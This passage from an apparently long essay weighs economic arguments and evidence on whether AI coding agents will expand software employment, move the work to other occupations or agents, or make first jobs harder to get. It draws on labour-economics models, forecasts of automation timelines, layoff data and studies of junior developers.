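At an elasticity of 2, the lower barrier to programming accounts for only 0.10 of the 0.35 gain in employment, by increasing the number of people willing to do the job. The other 0.25 comes from buyers responding to higher productivity, and would occur even if programming were no easier to enter.

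The share s also does not have to be large when AI makes many people capable of the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger calculate the supply shift by multiplying the number of newly qualified people by the share who would choose this occupation over their other options, then dividing by the number already in it. If AI qualified another 3.4 million Americans to be software developers and one in ten took such a job at current pay, that would add 340,000 people, equal to 20% of the country's 1.7 million developer jobs. The other nine in ten might make software at work or at home but would stay in their current occupations, such as nursing or accounting.

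The productivity gain may also be smaller than it looks to a programmer watching an agent write code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that large gains in coding activity shrank to much smaller gains in software releases, and attributes this to human steps that still slow the process. In the model, a should therefore measure finished software. If a is 0.1 instead of 0.5, employment stays the same at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by 0.15 at an elasticity of 2, while pay falls slightly in both cases. Small gains bring the optimistic and pessimistic employment forecasts much closer together.

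Demand elasticity can change over time, too. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) argues that demand for software has been elastic for decades, and notes that the number of US developers was still growing early that year. But he compares software with cloth, for which demand became less elastic. Machines removed most of the labour from making cloth in the nineteenth century, its price fell, and people bought so much more of it that textile employment grew for over a century. By the mid-twentieth century people had plenty of clothes, so lower prices no longer increased sales much, and employment fell. Bessen thinks software employment could also fall if people stopped wanting new or better products, though he doesn't expect this soon.

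### Which tasks AI takes over

The model takes the supply shift as given. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson, MIT researchers who study technology and work, offer a theory of what causes it. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that require different levels of expertise. A worker must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation.

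Automation can make an occupation easier or harder to enter, depending on which tasks it takes over. When machines take over the expert tasks, less skilled people can do the rest, so more of them enter and pay falls. When machines take over the simple tasks, the hard ones are left, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

Their main example compares two kinds of clerk who lost routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their hourly pay rose 39% after inflation, and their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the harder parts of their job, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell 13%, and their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

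Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 US occupations, measuring the expertise a task needs by how rare the words in its description are. But their slides for a 2026 lecture, also titled *Expertise*, show that changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the variation in pay growth between occupations and 2% of the variation in employment growth, after allowing for broad occupational groups. So the theory may correctly predict the direction of change for software and still be a poor guide to how many jobs there will be.

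Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that routine coding is among the simpler things a senior engineer does, whereas writing working code is the expert part of a junior engineer's job. AI frees senior engineers to work on design and difficult problems, so their pay should rise. Autor and Thompson predict that entry-level pay will fall, while entry-level employment may grow as people enter the field who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

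The second half of that prediction requires more than a machine that can write code. If a junior developer has to talk to users, write code and check that the program is secure, and the hardest of these tasks sets the entry requirement, then the effect of an agent depends on which task is hardest. If it is the security check, an agent that writes code but can't reliably check it doesn't lower the requirement. The job opens to newcomers only when the agent can do the checking as well. Hosseini and Lichtinger instead let strength in one task make up for weakness in another, so their entry requirement is a kind of average over the tasks that people still do. If the other tasks stay as hard as before, handing coding to an agent lowers that average only when coding is harder than the average task in the job, and raises it when coding is easier.

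In Autor and Thompson's mathematical model, machines become able to do harder and harder tasks. Experts earn more at first, because the machines do the easier parts of their job cheaply. Once machines can do the last expert task, anyone can do the job, so many newcomers enter and pay drops to the level of other unskilled work. Employment then slowly shrinks as automation spreads to other occupations. If software work followed this path, it would pay badly when it was easiest to enter.

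Voss's latest forecast is hard to reconcile with the hope that AI will open software jobs to many more people. By September 2026 Voss expected agents to take over reviewing, maintaining and deploying code, leaving people to decide what to build and what counts as good. Voss calls this work product engineering and says it pays $240,000. A job can pay that much only while few people can do it. If AI lets many more people do it well, the pay should fall.

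Early evidence on AI supports the theory's claim about pay better than its claim about entry. Klein Teeselink and Carey studied job advertisements in 39 countries. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), they found slightly higher pay in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks, over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. Hosseini and Lichtinger add that the same researchers found fewer advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite a Brazilian study by de Souza, in which AI used in production raised the employment of young and low-skilled workers by helping them with complex tasks. Voss and O'Reilly have the same mechanism in mind, but de Souza's finding is not evidence about programmers.

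None of these theories shows that demand for software will be elastic enough for employment to grow. Autor and Thompson and Hosseini and Lichtinger all assume an elasticity above one. Autor and Thompson acknowledge in a footnote that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason: the clerks who remained became so productive that employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

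### Beginners, experts and machines

The supply and demand model has one kind of worker and one rate of pay, so it cannot show who gets the new jobs. Even if demand is elastic, a firm with 90 experienced developers and 10 beginners could hire 18 more experienced developers and cut the beginners to 5. Its staff would grow by 13% while half the beginners' jobs disappeared. Autor and Thompson assume that experienced workers can do beginners' tasks but beginners can't do theirs. If this holds in software, a senior developer with an agent may compete for the work that Voss expected to go to newcomers.

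The model also assumes that somebody has to be paid to make each piece of software. When ε is above one, it therefore predicts that every rise in productivity adds jobs, without limit. That prediction would fail if agents could do everything, from working out what customers want to checking the result, because firms could produce any amount of software without hiring anyone. The price of software and the pay for making it would then depend on the cost of computing. An employer who could have an agent do a job for $5,000 would not pay a person more than that for the same result.

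Hosseini and Lichtinger leave this kind of replacement out of their main model. Its effect depends on the price of automated work and how easily firms can substitute it for labour, and they regard both as hard to measure. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models it for a whole economy. In its model, as machines take over more tasks, wages first rise because the economy becomes more productive, and later fall because machines displace workers. Wages collapse if task complexity has a limit, because machines eventually do every task, but they can rise forever if enough very complex tasks always remain.

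Bessen also says that growth in developer jobs could end if software were made without human labour. He thinks that for the near future people will still have to design new products and check that the software does what the design requires.

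## The case that the work will pass to other occupations and to AI agents

Software could become cheap and plentiful without many more people making a living by producing it. Accountants, scientists and managers might build the software they need while staying in their current jobs. Or coding agents might do so much of the work that the number of people who can code no longer matters. In either case, the barrier to producing software would fall, but the number of software workers would stay the same or shrink.

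### The spreadsheet precedent

Office workers have been writing small programs of their own since the first spreadsheets. Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) forecast that American workplaces would have 90 million computer users in 2012, over 55 million of whom would use spreadsheets or databases. They used official labour statistics to revise an older forecast by the software engineer Barry Boehm, who had relied partly on undocumented judgement to account for the spread of computers. *End User Software Engineering*, a research survey, compares these 55 million users with fewer than 3 million professional programmers.

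That ratio overstates how many people program, since keeping a list of addresses in a spreadsheet isn't programming. But even if only one in ten wrote formulas or database queries, which most would not have called programming, that would be 5.5 million people, nearly twice the number of professionals.

The spreadsheet precedent supports only part of the argument. Tens of millions of people started using spreadsheets and remained accountants or secretaries, which is what this view predicts for AI. But the number of computer workers in the United States also grew about sixfold between 1980 and 2014, so other work more than replaced any work that spreadsheets took from programmers.

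Another doubt is how many people want to make software. *I was wrong* (Kellogg, 2025) predicts that AI will enlarge the pool of people willing to put up with coding, but not by enough to move the work to them, because "most people just aren't interested". Kellogg predicts a steady decline of "boring code" jobs, and mentions a team of software engineers at a very large technology company who only changed configuration settings. Lack of interest may matter less than Kellogg thinks, because people also use tools that don't interest them to get results they need, as most accountants do with spreadsheets.

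### When a firm would rather equip the expert

Whether a firm gives its accountant a coding agent or pays a developer depends on what each option costs, including the cost of mistakes. Suppose the accountant needs a tool that matches invoices to payments. Her time costs the firm $50 an hour and a developer's costs $80 (all figures here are invented). Before AI, the accountant would have spent 10 hours explaining the job to the developer, who would then have spent 30 hours building the tool, for a total of 40 × $80 + 10 × $50, or $3,700. The accountant might have needed 200 hours to build it alone, mostly to learn programming, at a cost of $10,000, so the firm would have paid the developer.

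If both use agents, the developer builds the tool in 10 hours, but the accountant still spends 10 hours explaining the work to the developer. Their combined time costs 20 × $80 + 10 × $50, or $2,100. If the accountant builds the tool herself, it takes her 20 hours and costs $1,000. She is slower than the developer, but she doesn't have to explain details such as why one supplier always pays in two instalments. Cheaper coding has reduced the developer's main advantage but not the cost of explaining.

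The accountant's version may be more likely to contain a serious mistake. If the chance is 2 percentage points higher, her $1,100 saving is worth the risk only when such a mistake would cost less than $55,000 (1,100 ÷ 0.02). A mistake in a monthly report that she checks herself would probably cost less than that, but one in a program that pays suppliers probably wouldn't. The developer also becomes a better choice when many people will rely on the tool for years, since somebody has to maintain it after the accountant leaves.

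This matters for the optimists' case, which relies on projects that firms reject today because they cost too much. If the matching tool is worth $1,500 to the firm, it would still lose money by paying the developer $2,100 to make it, but it would come out ahead by letting the accountant do it. More software gets made and existing developers lose nothing, but the newcomer whom Voss once expected to do this kind of work is never hired.

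### Forecasts that agents will do the work

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", has a demanding definition of an Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for meeting that definition from late 2029 to mid-2028.

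The group first based such dates on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to base them on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They subtracted one from the speed-up, estimated how fast the remainder doubles, and extended the trend. For example, if engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, they would work five times as fast after 18 months.

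Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress in AI at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, including software work, will arrive before 2028.

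The forecasters reached similar dates by several methods. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. But the methods share much of their evidence, and the METR estimate, which influenced the forecasters most, covers one company and has a wide range (1.3 to 3 times the historical rate). Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, and the forecasters could not say with confidence why it had been wrong.

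In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the measurable forecasts in their earlier AI 2027 scenario and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects full automation to take much longer. The timing matters a great deal to someone starting a four-year computing degree in 2027. If full automation came in 2040, to take an arbitrary date, she would graduate about nine years before it. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could quite possibly do the whole job before she finishes her first year.

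In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI estimated that its own agents succeeded 46% of the time on two-to-four-hour research tasks and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users, well short of full automation. EconoTimes also reports a hypothetical survey question similar to the Automated Coder test. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, far from all of it, to keep the best coding agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agents were also taking over troubleshooting from internal support teams, but OpenAI's researchers still rarely used them for high-level planning.

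Agents can also be expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, over four times the median American developer's daily pay. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and a researcher may run many agents at once. But a comparable bill would give an ordinary firm a reason to keep people for some of the work.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

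Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, reject both forms of the argument. The two Princeton computer scientists describe software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, executing it (design and coding), and delivering it (including testing, integration and maintenance). AI has compressed the middle layer. They say the outer two will remain hard to automate even as models improve, and that both require people to understand the code, the business and the setting in which the software runs.

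Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deciding is hard to automate because its difficulty keeps rising. Once AI can make a decision well, a firm's competitors can use AI for it too, so making it well no longer gives the firm an advantage. People then move on to decisions that AI can't yet make. Delivery is hard to automate, they say, because somebody has to answer for the result. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. They argue that societies can insist on having that operator through law, policy and professional norms, even if AI becomes able to work alone.

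Their main evidence is the GitHub study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which covered 100,000 developers. With coding agents, developers wrote about eight times as many lines of code but made only 30% more releases. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports increases from the same study of 20% for releases and 65% for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. These numbers fit the sandwich quite well. If agents eliminated the time spent on one part of the job and the rest took as long as before, a 20–30% rise in output would mean that part had taken 17–23% of the time. In the surveys described earlier, developers estimated that coding took 11% and 29% of their time, which are on either side of that range. But a release can contain one small correction or a year's work, so counting releases may understate the gain.

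In *The Velocity Paradox*, an engineer describes having an agent write a feature that touched a company's database, cloud systems, mobile app and hardware. The code took an afternoon to write instead of a week, but then took weeks to test and merge.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they would "bet against" the idea that lawyers will make legal software and accountants will make accounting software. They distinguish vibe coding from "agentic engineering", where a professional supervises the agent and answers for the result. They argue that a firm can't replace engineers with vibe coders if customers depend on the product. They cite SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions with coding agents, in which vibe-coded changes introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of changes written by people alone. The developers had volunteered to be recorded, so the figure may not hold for others.

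They add that people made the same promise about FORTRAN, COBOL and the database language SQL, and that "it never happened". But the spreadsheet did fulfill that promise for a large class of small tasks. Their claim is more defensible if they mean that such tools never reduced the need for professionals. They also expect people to buy much more software as it gets cheaper, so they think the number of software engineers is likely to grow.

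### Layoffs attributed to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor found other explanations in every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined. Companies have repeatedly blamed AI for job cuts, but this may not mean that agents are already replacing developers.

In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and a data scientist there said AI had brought "very limited gains in productivity". Snap also cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. About 150 of those jobs were in its augmented-reality division, across many roles. Cuts caused by coding agents should have fallen on programmers throughout the company. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press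 linked the cuts to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive denied any connection.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box on their mass-layoff notices if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one had, the coffee company Nespresso, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers, or 0.2%. The form relies on employers to disclose AI's role, and they may see little benefit in doing so. But in a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble. If firms exaggerate AI's role to investors and leave it out of official forms, its actual role is probably somewhere between what the two suggest.

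Another of their surveys is less helpful to their case. Of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and 39% had made smaller ones, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories. They may be right, but a developer who loses a job because the boss expects an agent to do it has still lost it because of AI. If the agent can't do the job, the firm may later have to hire a replacement.

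Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that layoffs are a poor test of whether work is passing to agents. Firing people is expensive and loses knowledge that the firm needs to use AI well, so a firm that needs fewer developers can simply hire fewer. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The study leaves out the self-employed, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that some of the missing engineers may have started businesses. The layoff notices are evidence against the claim that AI has caused mass firings, but they don't rule out that it has taken some work from developers.

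### If agents also review, test and deploy

Voss assumes that agents will take over the rest of the development process, on the grounds that reviewing, testing and deploying code are not permanently harder for a machine than writing it. Voss notes that the best models went from fixing roughly 50% of the real bugs in one benchmark to roughly 95% in two years, though they scored only about 59% on harder tests. Some firms already use agents for review. AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* describes A Place for Mom, a company that helps families find care for older relatives, whose team puts code through ten stages of review by AI agents. The team produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months and merged 2,822. These figures show a high volume of work, but not how many mistakes got through or how much checking people still did.

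Narayanan and Kapoor are not entirely consistent about why delivery resists automation. They write that limits on AI's abilities are not the reason, but also that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to release critical software without fully testing and understanding it. Unreliability is a limit on ability, and better models could remove it. Accountability would remain, but it guarantees only that somebody is in charge. If the law requires only that a named person approve each release, one engineer might approve hundreds, but if that person must also understand the code, the work grows with the amount of software and many more engineers keep their jobs.

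Suppose a release takes 100 hours of human work: 20 for deciding what to build, 25 for writing the code and 55 for checking and delivering it. Suppose also that pay stays the same, computing costs nothing and prices follow labour costs. The table shows roughly how the number of jobs would change at demand elasticities of 0.5 and 1.2.

| What agents take over | Human hours left | Jobs at elasticity 0.5 | Jobs at elasticity 1.2 |
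|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 75 | −13% | +6% |
| Writing, checking and delivering | 20 | −55% | +38% |

While agents only write code, most software jobs are protected even if customers want little extra software, because people still do the rest of the work. Once agents also check and deliver the software, employment depends almost entirely on demand. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of more engineers could still come true, but that would require people to want far more software.

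The remaining 20 hours also need not go to a software engineer. In the invoice example, the firm had reason to pay a developer when the accountant's version was more likely to contain an expensive mistake. If agents catch such mistakes equally well for the accountant and the developer, that reason disappears, and the accountant already knows what the tool should do. So if Voss is right about agents, Narayanan and Kapoor's bet against software made by lawyers and accountants looks much worse. They nearly concede this when they write that the new roles will need a mix of software skills, AI skills and knowledge of a field, and that today's engineers may not be the best people to fill them.

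Writers disagree about whether people will keep even the job of making decisions. Willison (2026), a software developer, finds that AI already helps him decide and verify, but says that his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problem and the solution. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not do any given human task, including managing other AIs, because companies can pay people to be recorded doing the task and train models on the recordings. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, recalls an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the human share of decisions will never shrink.

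In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that his view of AI holds unless something breaks the trend, such as AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project believes that METR's November estimate shows the beginning of that. But Narayanan also argued that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The group's forecast doesn't contradict this, because it predicts when AI will be able to do something, not when a hospital or an insurer will let it.

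## The case that a first software job will become harder to get

Even if firms still need software engineers, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they may stop hiring inexperienced ones. A company could keep its senior developers, give them coding agents and hire nobody below them. Beginners would then have a harder time getting paid to make software, even though making it had become easier.

### The work juniors used to do

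A junior developer's first tasks are usually small, such as fixing a minor bug, adding a field to a form, or writing tests for a colleague's code. A senior developer explains what the code should do, the junior writes it, and the senior reviews it. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes this as how complex professions reproduce themselves, with beginners gradually acquiring judgement from limited tasks and other people's corrections.

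These tasks suit an agent for much the same reasons they suited a beginner. Somebody has already worked out what to do, and the result is small enough to check. A senior developer who has to write the instructions and review the code anyway can give the job to an agent and have the code back in minutes.

People still have to decide what to build and notice when the code is wrong. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano calls the level of skill this takes the "supervision threshold". People above it can use AI to produce much more, while those below it compete with AI because they can't tell when it has made a mistake. Garicano quotes a New York Times column in which a technology executive says his company no longer hires engineers below a level that usually takes three to seven years to reach.

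Employers seem to consider the type of task when choosing between AI and a new hire. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra entry-level work. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the tasks were standardised and clearly structured. The others read that the tasks required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone.

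Before the experiment, 31.3% of the managers expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, while 5.5% expected an increase. They also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers, though the effect was smaller, whereas the researchers had predicted that AI would increase demand for these workers. These are stated intentions, and many of the firms are manufacturers, so software companies may behave differently.

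### Seniority bias

Economists have long studied "skill-biased" technological change, in which a technology such as the computer raises demand for educated workers relative to less educated ones. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) instead compares junior and senior workers. A new computing graduate counts as highly skilled on the older measure, but demand for new graduates may still fall if AI does the work they do in their first two years.

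In their framework, AI affects the demand for juniors in three ways. It takes over some of their tasks completely. It makes them faster at the rest, so the firm needs fewer people for the same work. It also helps them do some tasks that only seniors could do before, which is the only one of the three effects that raises demand for juniors.

Suppose a firm has ten juniors and keeps producing the same amount of software. If agents take over 40% of the juniors' work, six people can do the rest. If AI also makes those people 25% faster, the firm needs only 4.8. If juniors then take over enough senior work to occupy one more person, it needs 5.8. To keep all ten, it would have to produce 72% more software.

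This explains how AI can help beginners more than experts at a given task and still reduce the number of beginners firms want to hire. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that, after 2023, American firms adopting AI increasingly dropped the tasks AI could do from their advertisements for junior jobs, but not from those for senior jobs. They found little sign of senior tasks moving into junior jobs.

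Firms may also cut junior hiring before agents can do the work, because it makes little sense to spend one year training someone for tasks they expect to automate the next. Hosseini and Lichtinger consider this a plausible reason that junior employment began to fall so soon after ChatGPT appeared, though they can't test it directly. If firms have overestimated the tools, some of those jobs should come back.

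### Who pays for training

Firms could stop training developers even though they will still need experienced ones in ten years if agents have not learned to replace them. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm that pays to teach general skills may lose the worker to a rival. Garicano explains that employers solved this problem by giving trainees useful work. A law firm could charge clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to read contracts, which paid for the training before the lawyer could leave.

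Suppose a junior developer earns $80,000 in her first year and takes up $30,000 worth of her seniors' time (the figures are invented). Before AI, her small tasks are worth $100,000 to the firm, so the firm loses $10,000 on her that year. What she learns adds $150,000 to the value of her later work. Most of that goes to her, because rivals will hire her away unless her pay rises. Allowing for the chance that she leaves anyway, the firm expects to keep $20,000, so it gains $10,000 on average by hiring her.

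But if an agent can do the same tasks for $10,000, her work on them is worth no more than that, and training her costs the firm $100,000. The training would still create $50,000 more than it costs, but the firm would lose $80,000, so it doesn't hire her. Its rivals make the same calculation, and a few years later they all need experienced developers but none of them has trained any.

A shortage of senior developers would raise their pay, but it would not necessarily make first jobs easier to get, because most of that gain would go to the developers rather than to the firms that had trained them.

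The junior could offer to work for less, but in this example the firm would break even only if she worked the whole year unpaid. She would eventually come out ahead, giving up $80,000 to gain $130,000, but few people can live for a year without pay, and banks don't usually accept future skills as security for a loan. Governments can cover part of the cost. Garicano notes that Singapore refunds up to 90% of wages when firms provide certified training. A 90% refund here would be $72,000, which would still leave the firm $8,000 short.

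In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when such a bargain survives. If a fully trained worker using AI produces more than about 2.72 times as much as AI alone (the exact threshold is the mathematical constant e), training is at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI.

A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid and can leave at any time to earn whatever she can produce. The expert passes on knowledge just fast enough to keep her, so the trainee's output must grow at the interest rate, r. If a graduate produces G a year and training lasts T years, the trainee starts at G × e^(−rT). Each year of her work is worth that same amount to the expert when discounted to the start, so the total is T × G × e^(−rT). This is largest when T = 1/r, and the trainee then starts at G/e, or 37% of a graduate's output.

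If AI alone produces less than 37% of what a graduate does, it replaces only work that would have been too basic for the trainee anyway. If it produces more, she has to start at a higher level, her training gets shorter, and the expert earns less from training her. Better AI can raise or lower its output relative to a graduate's, because it raises both the least a trainee must know to be useful and the most she can eventually produce. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls this "a race between the two". The exact threshold probably doesn't apply to software firms, which pay their juniors well and can't control what they learn elsewhere.

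Beginners could also learn less even if no jobs are lost. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each beginner acquires the skill of the expert she works with. When machines take over routine tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners, so some beginners learn from less skilled experts instead. Output rises at first, but growth can then slow. The result reverses if AI saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more beginners than before.

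There is some sign that smaller businesses have been picking up part of the hiring of beginners (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026, *AI tooling replaces entry-level coders*). Whether beginners learn less there depends on who teaches them, and a small firm may have excellent developers.

### Thirteen beginners in Brazil

For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, most of them in the state of Pernambuco. Nearly all thought it had become harder for beginners to enter the trade. One asked, "how are you supposed to get experience if you haven't had experience yet?" Another blamed the tools, saying "AI builds the code that juniors used to write".

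The interviewees thought employers now valued the ability to judge code more than the ability to write it. Most also felt they learned less deeply with AI, because they no longer had to search for answers or work through their own mistakes. Bastos and Ribeiro call this the "formative paradox": beginners need judgement to get hired, but AI removes some of the effort that used to help developers build it.

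To protect themselves, most of the beginners used AI only when they could check the result. One ignored that rule and let AI write part of a financial system whose business rules he didn't understand. The client noticed an error, and the team had to undo the work. In 12 of the 13 interviews, beginners had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write a piece of code and asked instead about business rules, project conventions or design. This saves seniors time, but they hear fewer of the basic questions that would show them what a beginner hasn't understood.

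The study is weak evidence that AI caused the higher barrier. Only two interviewees explicitly blamed AI, while three described a generally tight job market. Employers were also already hiring fewer beginners for other reasons. The researchers found participants through personal contacts and LinkedIn, and one person analysed all the interviews. Everyone they interviewed already had a job or an internship, so the study leaves out people who couldn't get one. Most had been in their roles for two years or less and probably had little experience of looking for work before ChatGPT.

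### Why a firm might hire juniors anyway

The opposing argument is that a junior with AI can do what used to take a more experienced developer, at a junior's salary. But her value to a firm depends on how much she adds to what an agent could produce without her. If AI doubles her output from 50 units to 100, but a senior's agent could produce 90 without her, she adds only 10. Firms have more reason to hire her for work that agents can't do.

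In February 2026, Nickle LaMoreaux, head of human resources at the computing and consulting company IBM, announced that IBM would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers. According to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), LaMoreaux said that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so IBM had to rewrite them. Its junior developers used to spend 34 hours a week coding, but now they also meet clients, work on marketing and build new products.

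LaMoreaux also argued that a firm without juniors would have to poach mid-level staff at a 30% premium and then teach them how the company works. On a salary of $120,000, the premium is $36,000 a year. Training the junior in the earlier example cost $100,000, so IBM could recover that cost if she stayed about three years at the normal salary. This argument is strongest for firms that employees rarely leave.

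It is hard to tell how much hiring followed. PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles* notes that IBM declined to give figures, so tripling could mean going from 200 hires to 600 or from 2,000 to 6,000. IBM counts career changers and people returning to work as entry-level, and it had cut about 1% of its workforce in 2025. In July 2026, IBM's shares fell by about 25% after poor preliminary results. Days later, People Matters' *IBM CHRO announces 3x entry-level hiring after $70 billion market value loss* reported that IBM was keeping to the plan. The article gave no hiring figures, and its main quotation from LaMoreaux came from the February conference.

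Other employers also report more junior hiring. IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs* cites a survey by the advisory firm Teneo in which 67% of chief executives worldwide said AI was increasing their entry-level headcount. Only 5.5% of the German managers expected AI to increase entry-level hiring. The median German firm had just 38 employees, which may explain part of the gap. The chief executives may also have been describing their companies favourably.

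Redesigned jobs can still be harder to get. In a survey by IBM (2026), 71% of human resources chiefs named the ability to supervise, check and override AI as the workforce's most essential skill. Senior developers acquired much of that skill by doing the small tasks that firms now give to AI agents. So IBM could hire more beginners and still reject many it would have accepted five years ago.

### What each side predicts

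The two sides expect different things of job advertisements, pay and training.

| | If agents replace juniors | If AI makes juniors more valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Job requirements | First jobs require more experience, or skills that firms used to teach | First jobs involve less routine coding and more work with customers or on design, with no extra experience required |
| Pay and hiring | Firms hire fewer juniors, and junior pay falls further behind senior pay | Firms hire more juniors, and the pay gap narrows |
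| Training | Firms spend less on beginners and poach more mid-level staff | Beginners get responsibility sooner, and firms set aside tasks for them to learn on |

Early signs on job requirements are mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that some employers already expected new hires to have skills that firms once taught. Junior job advertisements have also changed since mid-2023 in how much they involve work that AI can do. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) attributes about 60% of that change to employers advertising a different mix of jobs, 18% to employers changing the tasks within the same kind of job, and 22% to the two together.

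Changes in junior pay are informative only alongside changes in hiring. If both fall, employers want fewer juniors. If pay falls while hiring rises, more people have become able to do the work, as Autor and Thompson predict. If both rise, juniors have probably become more valuable. Average junior pay can also rise because firms hire only the strongest applicants, which would narrow the gap between junior and senior pay even as first jobs became harder to get. High interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also reduce junior hiring, but they would not explain why it fell most where juniors did standardised tasks.

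Some firms may try to keep giving people the tasks they learn from. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has founded a company that scores each task by how much AI speeds it up and how much skill it builds. Clients automate the tasks that teach little and leave people the ones that teach a lot. They give up some of the time that AI would have saved, so a firm that expects its juniors to leave has little reason to do this.

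The effects of training fewer people will take years to appear. A firm that hired no juniors in 2025 would start to run short of mid-level developers around 2028 to 2030. If the pay of experienced developers rises steeply by then, firms will have cut junior hiring too far. But if AI agents have acquired the judgement those juniors would have learned, the firms may not need the missing developers.

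## Whether people without coding training can produce working software

All three views assume that people who can't code can now get working software made. Much of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell coding agents and have records of what people ask the agents to do. Experiments with untrained people are rare, and most of the evidence doesn't cover what happens after a first version seems to work.

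### 400,000 sessions with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, and the agent took around ten actions in response to each. A Claude model used the transcripts to classify the sessions by the user's occupation, the user's expertise and the outcome, and no researcher read them.

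The model inferred occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents a user mentioned. Its instructions were not to treat coding as a sign that the user was a programmer, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. It could assign an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

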